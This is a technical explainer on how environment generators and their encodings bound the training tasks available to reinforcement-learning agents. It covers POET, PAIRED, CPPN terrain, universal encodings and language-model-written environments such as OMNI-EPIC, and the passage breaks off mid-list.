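# Environment encodings and designers' limits on automatically generated training tasks

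## How programs generate training tasks for other programs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical score for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. People often build these worlds by hand, but a growing body of research instead uses an environment generator, a program that creates new training environments. The generator's designer chooses an encoding, the form in which the generator describes an environment, instead of choosing each task. The encoding determines which tasks the generator can produce.

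### A walker on a course

*Bipedal Walker* is a standard exercise in Gymnasium, a public library of training environments. A two-legged robot must cross a strip of uneven ground from left to right without falling over. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) modified the exercise so that a program could vary the ground's gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness.

The state is everything true of the simulated world at one moment, from the speed of each joint to the shape of the ground. The agent receives only part of it, an observation of 24 numbers. Ten are laser rangefinder readings of the terrain, and 14 describe the robot's own body, such as the tilt of its hull and whether each leg touches the ground. The observation doesn't include coordinates, so the agent can't directly read how far it has travelled. The agent then outputs an action, which is four numbers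 that drive the motors at the hips and knees. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Wang and colleagues used a small neural network as the policy, and training changes the network's weights.

The reward at each step is 130 times the distance moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting the hull and using the motors. A fall subtracts 100 points. An attempt, called an "episode", ends when the robot falls, finishes the course, or reaches 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved only if the robot reached the far end with a score of at least 230. Such a rule is a success check, meaning code, or sometimes another model, that decides whether the agent has completed the task, separately from the reward that drives training.

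An environment is the simulated world together with its rules, its reward and the conditions that end an attempt. A task is what the agent has to achieve in that world, as defined by the reward and the success check. Companies that train language models use the words more loosely. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in that industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the available actions plus the files, websites or applications those actions affect, and a task as a written instruction plus a grader. They call the boundary "somewhat fuzzy".

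### Why hand-made environments run out

Designers can't rely on training agents directly on the hardest courses. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses, with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps, and trained new agents on each in five separate runs. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the threshold of 230. The agents learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, because standing still loses almost no reward and falling carries a penalty of 100. Agents that had trained on a growing collection of other courses, and moved between them, completed the difficult ones. For many courses, even training on a single sequence of gradually harder versions did not work.

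A course that the agent always completes is no better than one it never completes. For group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, this follows from the arithmetic. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as one of the standard tools for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is weighted by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts score 1 for success and 0 for failure. With four successes, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1, and the update favours whatever the successful attempts did. With eight successes or none, every reward equals the average, so the task gives no signal.

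*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) measures the usefulness of a question by p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This "learnability" is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also puts the peak at one half. The zero values are well supported, but the case for one half as the best rate is weaker, because the supporting proof about expected improvement assumes a very simplified learning setting. In practice, the acceptable range is also wider: several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted success on at least 2 to 3% of attempts, and a task might stay in use until its pass rate reached about 70%.

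So an environment is useful for training only for a limited time, which gets shorter as agents improve. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-built environments as static, because they behave the same way however much the agent has improved, and the agent can learn nothing more from them once it solves the existing tasks. Replacements are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task between $200 and $2,000.

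Freely available environments do not fill the gap either. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, collected 47,678 terminal environments, in which a language model works by typing commands into a computer. They kept 127. Each had to pass quality and solvability checks and be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts, taking 30 turns or more on average. These figures don't separate environments rejected as too easy from those rejected as broken. Fan and colleagues complain of both, so the drop to 127 probably overstates how much of the pool has become too easy for stronger models.

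### The loop

Most generators repeat some version of the same cycle: propose, decode, filter, train, test, and store. The designer makes a choice at each step.

A proposal describes an environment that is not yet running. POET, Wang and colleagues' system for developing obstacle courses and walkers together, copies the description of an existing course and randomly changes some of its numbers. It copies only courses whose walker already scores 200 or more. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use a language model for this step. Their system, DiCode, picks an earlier environment and gives the model its description and the agent's recent success rates. The model describes a new environment in ordinary language, then writes a Python program that implements it. Here the designer has chosen the encoding, the starting examples and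 the instructions for changing them.

Fixed software, called the decoder, then turns the description into an environment the agent can act in. For the walker, the decoder is a physics simulator and a routine that lays out terrain. For DiCode, it is the engine of Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat, which runs the generated program. The designer picks the decoder, so the agent can train only in environments that the decoder can build. Any list of terrain numbers within the permitted ranges yields a course, but a program may not run, so DiCode generates more programs than it needs and discards those that fail to compile or that crash in a short trial.

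The next step is to filter the candidate tasks. POET tries each new course with a walker and keeps it only if the score falls between 50 and 300, giving priority to courses unlike those it already has. Fan and colleagues require that a reference solution pass the success check and that an empty solution fail it. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a pipeline that generates terminal tasks without human annotation, discards roughly half of its candidates. The designer chooses the thresholds, novelty measures and solvability tests, and these can be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that when language models write both the environments and the checks, even heavy filtering cannot fully guarantee correctness.

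The system then trains agents in the surviving environments, using a learning algorithm that the designer supplied. POET trains a separate walker for each course, while DiCode trains one agent on a mixture of environments. A fifth of that mixture is always the unmodified game, so that the agent keeps practicing the task it is meant to learn. To test its walkers, POET tries those from other courses on each course and replaces the current walker if another does better. DiCode records the agent's success rates, and its developers separately score the agent on 1,024 unseen game worlds. The system stores environments and results in an archive and uses them as the starting point for the next round of proposals. Designers also decide what the archive discards. POET, for example, caps the number of active courses and drops the oldest.

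DiCode depends heavily on feeding test results back to the language model that proposes environments. When Mitsides and colleagues withheld the earlier environment and the agent's success rates from the model, the agent's mean score on the game fell from 48.55 to 41.12, about the same as with no generated environments (41.59). Fan and colleagues argue that such feedback becomes less useful as failures become rare, because a generator that looks for the agent's failures then has less information to use. Their generator makes environments harder without using results from the agent in training, and a scheduler moves the agent on once it passes more than six of eight attempts. With this method, two open models gained 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal work. The method also outperformed one driven by feedback. Both systems use the agent's success rate,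 but DiCode uses it to shape new environments, while Fan and colleagues' system uses it only to decide when the agent moves on.

### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They start from a complete environment, which they model as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; "partially observable" means that the agent may not see the whole state. A POMDP is a list of seven items, ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

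- A is the set of actions, such as the walker's motor commands.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- T is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and returns Δ(S), a probability distribution over the next state. For the walker, T is the physics.
- I is the observation function, which maps a state to what the agent receives.
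- R is the reward function, which maps a state to a number.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

If a policy π earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on during an attempt, its utility is U(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the last step.

An underspecified environment adds one item to a POMDP, Θ (capital theta), the set of values that its free parameters can take. The transition function now takes a state, an action and a parameter value: T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S). Choosing a setting θ turns the underspecified environment M into one complete POMDP, M_θ. Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every time step, so a full setting is a sequence of values. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses a simpler version in which a single θ gives one complete environment, often called a level.

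The generator is then an environment policy, Λ : Π → Δ(Θᴴ), which takes the current agent policy and returns a probability distribution over settings to train it on. Π is the set of possible agent policies, H is the number of time steps, and Θᴴ is the set of parameter sequences of that length.

Dennis and colleagues tried several choices of Λ in a maze whose free parameters were the positions of the agent, the goal and the blocks. Uniformly random settings scatter the blocks and seldom form walls. A generator that minimises the agent's utility is rewarded for walling off the goal. Their own method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and rewards the generator for regret, U(second agent) − U(first agent), on the same maze. An impossible maze gives the generator no reward, because both agents fail, so its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet. On a hand-designed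 labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained with the utility-minimising generator and 0% for those trained on random settings.

Θ appears only in the transition function T, so the designer fixes the actions, observations, states, reward function and discount, and also decides what T does with each θ. A maze generator can move the goal to a far corner, but it cannot reward the agent for something other than reaching the goal, give it new moves, or turn the maze into an obstacle course for a walker.

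Even so, Θ can mathematically be any set, including the set of all programs in some language. A designer who stores a goal or a scoring rule in the state can let θ vary those as well. The restriction comes from what the designer puts in Θ and which parts of the environment θ controls.

### Open-endedness and a larger free part

Researchers who want a larger Θ often have in mind an open-ended system, meant to keep producing new and learnable things without a fixed final goal. Wang and colleagues used the term for the potential of algorithms like POET to keep creating new and more complex capabilities without bound. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition, in which a system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who watches them and tries to predict later ones. The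 products are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there is always a less predictable product still to come. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes any later product easier to predict.

An observer watching random static on a television soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one. Mitsides and colleagues note a similar problem in training loops. An environment whose outcome is mostly luck can hold a success rate p near one half indefinitely, so a filter based on p(1 − p) keeps selecting it while the agent learns nothing.

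A system can have a large number of tasks without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3-D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network. They do not separate the two causes, so the plateau is only partial evidence that the task space was too narrow.

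Code is the obvious way to widen the range of tasks that can be generated. Mitsides and colleagues describe most earlier work in unsupervised environment design as "restricted to low-dimensional parameters", and in their formal setting the reward, the transition function and the starting state all depend on the level. A DiCode program can change how combat works or what the agent carries at the start. The designers still control the game engine, the interface to it and the structure of the reward, and a level's goal must combine achievements already defined in the game. Other systems, such as OMNI-EPIC, also have language models write environments as programs, but don't tie them to progress in one target game. How does generating a whole program instead of a few numbers affect the designer's control over training and the agents it produces?

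## What an encoding is and what makes one more expressive

An encoding is a function g : D → E, called the decoder, from the set D of permitted descriptions to the set E of all environments. The reachable set is the decoder's range, g(D), which contains every environment that at least one description produces. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) defines an "environmental encoding" in almost the same way, as a mapping from a vector of parameters to an instance of an environment. The definition here also allows descriptions that are not vectors, such as sentences and Python programs. In the notation of unsupervised environment design, D is Θ, and g maps a setting θ to the complete environment M_θ.

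A description specifies an environment only when combined with a decoder. The number 1.2 becomes a stump 1.2 units high only because a terrain routine draws it that way, and another routine could treat the same number as the strength of gravity. A search can produce only environments in the reachable set, g(D), however long it runs. A search with limited time finds only some of these, and at any moment the generator is much more likely to propose some environments than others.

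### Counting mazes

The mazes that Dennis and colleagues used to test PAIRED show why the size of a reachable set says little about its variety. Each maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall. The agent can start on any of 169 tiles and the goal can go on any of the other 168, which leaves 167 tiles for the blocks. The number of different mazes is therefore

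169 × 168 × [C(167, 0) + C(167, 1) + … + C(167, 50)] ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tiles from n. Going through them at a billion a second would take about 2 × 10³¹ years.

These environments are all mazes, and a larger grid would allow far more of them without adding a locked door or an opponent. POET can generate infinitely many environments, ignoring rounding, because the roughness of the ground can take any value within a range, but all of them are obstacle courses.

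An encoding's expressiveness is the range of kinds of environment it can describe. "Kind" is a vaguer notion than number, but a practical test is to check which parts of the environment a description can change.

### What a description can control

Designers have freed different parts in different systems:

- The maze generator and POET both vary the layout, meaning where things are and what shape they have.
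- Dynamics are the rules by which actions change the world. In another experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the generator applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step, so the same motor command could have different effects.
- A description can contain the goal itself. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that keeps inventing tasks its current problem solver cannot do but a modified solver can. For tasks that involve acting in an environment, each description includes a program that tests whether the solver has reached the goal.
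- The same description sets a limit on the number of time steps, which is an ending condition.
- The agent's senses can vary too. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used random programs as environments, and each program computed what the agent observed.
- So can its actions. Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023), in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, evolved the bodies of simulated creatures along with the terrain. A separate string of 288 bits described each creature's parts and how they moved.

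A very short description can change an environment greatly, depending on what it controls. Legg and Veness used the first bit of each program to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward. That bit gives only two versions of an environment, but whatever earns points in one loses them in the other, and no two of the 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes differ in that way.

### Wider encodings can be harder to search

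Dennis and colleagues also tried a second encoding for their mazes. The generator moved through the 169 tiles in order, and at each one it placed the agent, the goal, a block or nothing. This removed the cap of 50 blocks, which raised the number of possible mazes to 169 × 168 × 2¹⁶⁷, or about 5 × 10⁵⁴. The new reachable set contained all the old mazes and was almost nine million times larger.

The results were much worse with the second encoding. The paths that agents learned to solve had an average length of about 2, against about 15 with the first. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator produced impossible mazes more often under the second encoding, and so had no regret to learn from. The encoding's rules may also have contributed. If the generator placed the agent or the goal again, the new position replaced the old one, so a generator choosing at random would usually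 leave both among the last few tiles it visited, in the bottom right-hand corner, with only a short path between them. The second encoding could express more, but on either explanation an untrained generator using it was less likely to propose anything useful.

The first encoding has a different weakness. It describes each maze in a huge number of ways. The generator makes 52 placements with 169 options each, so there are 169⁵², or about 7 × 10¹¹⁵, possible sequences for 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes. Azad, Gur and colleagues (2022), in *CLUTR*, point out that even a wall of four blocks has a separate description for every order in which the generator might list them, which makes 24 descriptions.

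They dealt with this by adding a learned decoder. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses examples into short vectors and reconstructs them, on randomly generated tasks whose block positions they had sorted. The generator then picked a single point in the compressed space, and the network turned it into a full list of positions. The network can output only lists that the original encoding already allowed, so the set of reachable tasks did not grow. Even so, the trained agents solved unseen navigation tasks at a 45% higher rate than PAIRED's agents and did better on 14 of the 16 tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the generator's simpler job, since it made one decision per maze instead of dozens.

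### From eight numbers to a network that draws terrain

For the original POET, Wang and colleagues described each course with eight numbers and a random seed. Stump height, gap width and step height each take two numbers, the ends of a range from which the decoder draws the size of each obstacle. The number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground take one each. The seed makes the random draws repeatable. A course starts flat, and mutations introduce and change the obstacles as follows:

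| Parameter | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

A designer can read the bounds from such a table. No stump will be taller than 5, no gap will be wider than 10, and no obstacle will be of a type the table doesn't list. These maximums are generous, because the standard hard version of the walking exercise has stumps up to 2 and gaps up to 3.

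Enhanced POET replaced the eight numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network whose nodes can each apply a different mathematical function. Wang and colleagues allowed the identity (which leaves a value unchanged), sine, sigmoid, square and hyperbolic tangent. The decoder feeds the network each horizontal position x along the course and uses the output as the height of the ground there.

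If the network computes h(x) = ax + b, the ground is a straight slope, or flat if a is 0. If a mutation adds a sine node, the network might compute h(x) = ax + b + c·sin(kx), which puts evenly spaced hills on the slope. Squaring x before it reaches the sine node gives c·sin(kx²), and the hills get closer together towards the right. NEAT, the algorithm that makes these changes, adjusts the network's weights and sometimes adds or removes a node or a connection. Courses therefore tend to start simple and become more complex as the networks grow.

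A CPPN has no fixed size, so the description can keep getting longer, while a POET course always takes eight numbers and a seed. Wang and colleagues write that CPPNs can in theory express any possible landscape at any conceivable resolution. This is too strong if "landscape" has its everyday meaning, because the network gives only one height for each position. It can't represent overhangs, tunnels, ceilings or anything that moves.

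The new encoding also keeps the reward, ending conditions, success check, observations and actions of the original POET. Zhou and Vanschoren (2022), in *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills*, extended the method to three dimensions by giving the network two coordinates and reading off a height for each point on a plane. They blended in some random bowl shapes and trained a six-legged robot on the resulting terrain, but the task was still to walk across it. Norstein and colleagues, who also drew their terrain with CPPNs, say that their system's terrains are unbounded but the task of locomotion is not. They expect that they will have to evolve the tasks as well.

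### Measuring novelty without a list of features

To favour unfamiliar courses, POET must measure how different two courses are. This was easy in the original version because the measure compared the same hand-picked features that the encoding used, such as stump height. CPPNs have no common list of features to compare. Two networks with different nodes and connections may produce nearly the same terrain, and a small change to one weight may alter a whole course.

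Wang and colleagues therefore stopped comparing descriptions and compared how agents perform. Their measure is the Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization, or PATA-EC. It works in three steps:

1. Run every agent, both those in active use and those in the archive, on the course and record the scores.
2. Clip the scores at a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound an agent has simply failed, and above the upper one it is already competent, so differences out there carry no useful information.
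3. Replace the scores with ranks and rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

Each course has a list of numbers, one per agent, and the distance between two courses is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their lists. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose three agents have rescaled ranks of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on flat ground. If a course with stumps reverses the order, its list is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the distance between the two lists is √(1 + 0 + 1) ≈ 1.41. In Wang and colleagues' example of how this could happen, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but its gait carries it over high stumps and puts it first. A third course on which the agents rank in the same order as on flat ground would have a distance of 0 from flat ground, even if it looked quite different.

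Wang and colleagues put PATA-EC into the original POET, with the old encoding, to see how much computation this generality added. The system produced courses as diverse and as difficult as it had with the hand-designed measure, but needed 82.4% more computation, counted in training steps. That seems reasonable for a measure that works with almost any encoding. But designers can no longer state in advance which features of the terrain make a course new, because novelty under PATA-EC depends on whichever agents the system happens to have trained.

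### The original flattens and the enhanced version continues

To measure whether a system was still producing anything new, Wang and colleagues also counted the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). An environment counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents the run has produced so far, and if some agent eventually solves it. The second condition excludes impossible courses.

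Wang and colleagues compared the original POET with Enhanced POET over 60,000 iterations, and the published curves show the median of five runs. One run of this length takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two versions did about equally well at first. The original plateaued after around 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET kept adding solved environments at a nearly steady rate, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its encoding, which supports only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes. They attribute Enhanced POET's later slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn.

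The algorithm changed along with the encoding, so the comparison does not isolate the encoding's effect. Enhanced POET also had a new novelty measure, PATA-EC, and a stricter rule for moving agents between courses. Separate tests on the old encoding provide some indirect evidence. PATA-EC matched the diversity and difficulty of the original system but used more computation, and the stricter transfer rule matched them with 79.7% of the original computation. Neither change seems to have produced a wider variety of courses by itself, so the encoding is the most likely reason for the longer run. A direct test would need an ANNECS curve for the enhanced algorithm with the eight-number encoding. The old algorithm can't be tested with CPPNs because its novelty measure can't compare the courses they generate.

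Norstein and colleagues provide further evidence that the search matters when the encoding stays the same. They used CPPN terrain throughout and compared two versions of a search that kept a grid of terrain-and-creature pairs and stored the best pair found for each cell. The first version sorted terrain by its maximum height and average steepness. The second sorted it by the number of nodes in the CPPN and by how badly an autoencoder reconstructed the terrain, a changing measure of novelty. After 29 runs of each, the first version, which used hand-picked features, had found considerably more distinct terrains, although the two had solved about the same number. Part of the evaluation favoured the first version because it used nearly the same features, but the count of distinct terrains avoided this bias by comparing heights directly.

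ANNECS is also a count, so it has the same weakness as the count of mazes. Each environment that Enhanced POET added was another terrain for the same walker. Wang and colleagues expect even the ANNECS curve to flatten eventually, when the system can generate no new terrain that the walker is physically able to cross.

### When a string of bits is also a program

Not every encoding fits on a line from "parameters" to "code", with POET's eight numbers near one end and Python programs at the other. For example, a string of bits that goes to an interpreter can serve as both parameters and code. The generator can flip the bits one at a time, much as POET changes a stump height, and the interpreter runs the string as a program.

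The case is hardest when the interpreter is universal. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives the definition, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. A machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that

U(vx) ≃ V(x) for all strings x.

The symbol ≃ means that either both sides give the same output or neither gives any. The prefix v contains the instructions for imitating V. If V is POET's terrain routine and x describes a course, U produces the same course from the string vx. V could be any decoder that a computer can run, so U's reachable set includes the reachable sets of all such decoders, even though each description is still only a vector of bits. An encoding like this is a candidate for Darwin completeness, Jeff Clune's term for the ability to produce any possible learning environment.

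An encoding of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ environments, whatever the decoder, but this limit is loose. A POET course, which is a row of stumps and gaps, takes up 288 bits, at 32 bits for each number and for the seed. With a different decoder, the same 288 bits could hold a program of roughly 90 symbols in BF, the programming language that Legg and Veness used, which has eight basic symbols. When Legg and Veness looked through their randomly generated environments, many with programs a third of that length, about 30 symbols, already seemed incomprehensible to them.

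Legg and Veness built a test of machine intelligence rather than a training system, but their set-up shows how a decoder can limit a universal language. In each cycle the interpreter gives the program the agent's latest action and a history of earlier ones, then runs it. The first symbol of the output becomes the reward and the next becomes the observation, so the program controls the dynamics, the reward and what the agent sees. The decoder scales every reward to between −100 and +100, allows only a fixed set of symbols (five in the main tests), and ends each trial after a set number of cycles. Legg and Veness also discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle, so their test can't reach every environment that the language can express. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit, and raising it had no measurable effect on the agents' scores.

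In Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, the designer can choose the bounds on tasks. Tasks are bit strings, and the permitted set may include all computable task descriptions or only a small part of them. Schmidhuber writes that the system's behaviour depends on this set, on which programs may solve and invent tasks, and on the search method. If all of these are fully general, few limits remain beyond those of computation itself. He advises against running such a version in an uncontrolled situation, such as on networked computers with access to physical devices.

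A universal decoder still makes some environments far more likely than others. If a generator picks bits at random until it has a complete program, it produces any given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the probability. Which environments have short programs depends on the language. Legg and Veness note that an interpreter resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments that can be described compactly as lists, while one resembling Prolog, a language built around logic, would favour environments with logical rules.

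*Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that changing the universal machine alters the weight of each environment by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If one machine needs a 100-bit prefix to simulate another, an environment can become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) found that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing up all computable environments, can misbehave drastically under an unlucky or adversarial choice of universal machine. Their result is about an agent's starting assumptions, not a generator of training tasks, but in both cases the choice of machine matters even though every candidate can express the same things. A designer who adopts a universal interpreter still chooses its language, and so influences which environments the generator will produce often and which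 it will almost never produce.

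## Encodings that can describe any environment

Jeff Clune, who coined the term Darwin completeness and helped develop POET, complained in *AI-GAs* (2019) that POET could produce only the challenges that its list of numbers and its physics simulator allowed. No combination of stump heights and gap widths produces a door, a tire swing, a world to swim in, a game of chess or a branch of mathematics to learn. The simulator also could not produce sounds or smells.

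The complaint is part of a larger proposal for AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), which would find a way to build general AI with as little human design as possible. An AI-GA would have to discover neural network architectures, learning algorithms and effective training environments. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least understood of the three. The precedent is biological evolution, in which new organisms create niches for others. Gazelles created one for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. An encoding that allows only obstacle courses can't produce that kind of variety.

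### Darwin completeness and Generative Teaching Networks

A decoder g : D → E would be Darwin complete if its reachable set g(D) were all of E. The name is modeled on "Turing complete", which describes a programming language or machine that is universal, given enough time and memory.

No encoding that a computer can use describes literally every environment. Suppose an environment has a single lever that gives a reward with probability p. Each real number p between 0 and 1 gives a different environment, and there are uncountably many such numbers. A computer stores descriptions as finite strings of symbols, which can be listed as number 1, number 2 and so on, so they can't cover every p. This gap matters little in practice, because a finite string can specify p as precisely as anyone likes. A more useful definition would require an encoding to describe every environment that a computer can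 simulate to any chosen accuracy.

Clune's first candidate was the Generative Teaching Network (GTN), a neural network that produces training data or environments for a second network, the student. The student learns from this output and is then tested on a target task. Every part of this process is differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a small change in any of the GTN's weights would affect the student's final score. They can work back from the score through all of the student's training and adjust the GTN to teach better.

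Clune and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A student trained only on the GTN's output learned to recognise real digits four times faster than one trained on the real images. The generated images looked nothing like digits to humans.

The argument that GTNs are Darwin complete is theoretical. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier outputs back in as inputs, are Turing complete, so a GTN could in principle generate a 3-D world with sound and touch, or an opponent to play against. But that result applies to idealised networks with unlimited precision and running time. In the experiment, the GTN generated labelled images, which have no actions or rules of change, and it did so for one fixed target task instead of inventing new ones. Clune warned that GTNs might be too expressive to search and suggested that designers could restrict the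 worlds to realistic physics. Clune had also not settled what an open-ended generator should be rewarded for.

### Programs as a general encoding

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) argued for encoding environments as ordinary computer programs. They point out that most earlier encodings describe one fixed part of a larger environment, such as the walls of a maze or the shape of a landscape. An encoding can be universal within its part, as Enhanced POET's networks nearly are for landscapes, and still offer no principled way to add anything else. To add a door to one of those landscapes, a designer would have to devise a format for describing doors and extend the decoder to build them, then do the same for keys. A program can define a door, a key and the rule that connects them without any change to the programming language.

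Lehman and colleagues also use doors to explain why an environment should be able to keep growing. The invention of the door created a use for keys, which led to lock picks. They imagine agents that add such inventions to a shared world, each one written as a program, so that the world never runs out of new problems.

The usual objection to encoding environments as programs was that nobody could search through programs effectively. Genetic programming, the field that evolves programs by random changes, had struggled with this for decades. If POET raises a stump by 0.2, the new course resembles the old one, but a random change to a line of code more often breaks the program or makes it do something unrelated. Researchers also had to list in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, and that list itself limited which environments could evolve.

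Lehman and colleagues' solution was to let a language model make the changes. They used a fairly small model (300 million parameters) trained on edits that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub and the messages explaining them. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model proposes a plausible edit.

They compared random mutations with a language model's edits on a short function that should add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two. As the number of bugs rose, the chance that one random mutation would repair the function fell exponentially, and with all five bugs none of 100,000 attempts succeeded. The language model could fix all five in a single edit.

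The main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of joints and springs. The search sorted robots by height, width and mass into a 12 × 12 × 12 grid (1,728 cells) and kept the best robot in each cell. Each run tested 1,024,000 programs, and the search filled nearly the whole grid from most of the hand-written starting programs. The original model had not been trained on any examples from this domain.

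This is good evidence that a language model makes it practical to search the space of programs, but the programs described robots, and the environment was always flat ground. The interface for building the robots also limited the strength of springs and the number attached to each joint, and kept joints a minimum distance apart, because extreme designs could break the physics engine. The claim that programs can describe whole environments was not demonstrated until other researchers built generators that wrote such programs.

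### From "Turing complete" to "any environment"

Faldor, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2024) built such a generator, *OMNI-EPIC*. They argue that because Python is Turing complete, a system that writes Python "could potentially create any computable environment". This is true in principle, but the system must meet three conditions to be able to make any computable environment in practice.

The environment has to be computable. Suppose an environment shows the agent a computer program and gives it one point for correctly saying whether that program would ever stop. Every program either stops or doesn't, so the rule is definite. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, so no Python reward function can score this environment. Few designers would want such an environment, and computability is the least troublesome of the conditions.

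The environment also has to run fast enough to train an agent. DiCode, the generator for the game Craftax, trains its agent for two billion steps. At one second per step, that would take about 63 years with a single copy of the generated world, or about 23 days with the 1,024 parallel copies DiCode uses. A faithful simulation of weather or a living cell may be computable but too slow for training.

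Finally, the search has to find the program, and almost none of the roughly 10¹⁹⁷⁸ strings of 1,000 printable characters is a working environment. A language model solves much of this problem because it has learned what working code looks like, but it also makes some environments much more likely than others. Faldor and colleagues say they can't rule out that their system produces environments similar to ones in the model's training data. They looked online for the same environments and found none, which is some evidence against exact copies but weaker evidence against close variants.

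Code doesn't guarantee a Turing-complete encoding either. In *OCTAX*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) had a language model write whole arcade games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s. CHIP-8 has 35 instructions, 4 kilobytes of memory, 16 keys, a black-and-white display of 64 by 32 pixels and a single tone for sound. A CHIP-8 program can define its own rules and goals, but the machine's fixed memory limits it to a finite number of states.

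Environments on the small machine take little compute to run. Radji and colleagues ran 350,000 steps per second across 8,192 copies of a game on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, two billion steps would take about an hour and a half, not counting the time the agent needs to learn. Their generator sends compiler errors back to the language model until the game compiles, then produces the functions that read the score and detect the end of the game. It wrote a target-shooting game at three levels of difficulty from a short description. Trained agents scored 10, 9 and 8 on them, so the levels got harder in the intended order.

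Recovering the rules of existing games proved less reliable. Radji and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to recover the score and ending functions of 21 games. It matched their hand-written score functions in 57% of cases and their ending functions in 19%, often missing endings that depended on several conditions at once. The model had little context and no chance to debug, and some answers that didn't match may still have been valid, so these figures are probably well below what current models can do.

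### OMNI-EPIC step by step

In POET, the designers wrote one reward and one set of ending conditions for every course. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes new ones for each task, along with the world itself. The system builds on an earlier one, OMNI, which used language models to choose tasks that were both learnable and interesting, but only from a narrow, predefined set. OMNI-EPIC repeats the following cycle:

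1. An archive holds the tasks the system has learned and those it has tried and failed, each as a description in English and a Python program. Faldor and colleagues start it off with a few short descriptions.
2. The system picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and shows them to a language model. The model proposes a new task in words, for example "cross a bridge with moving segments".
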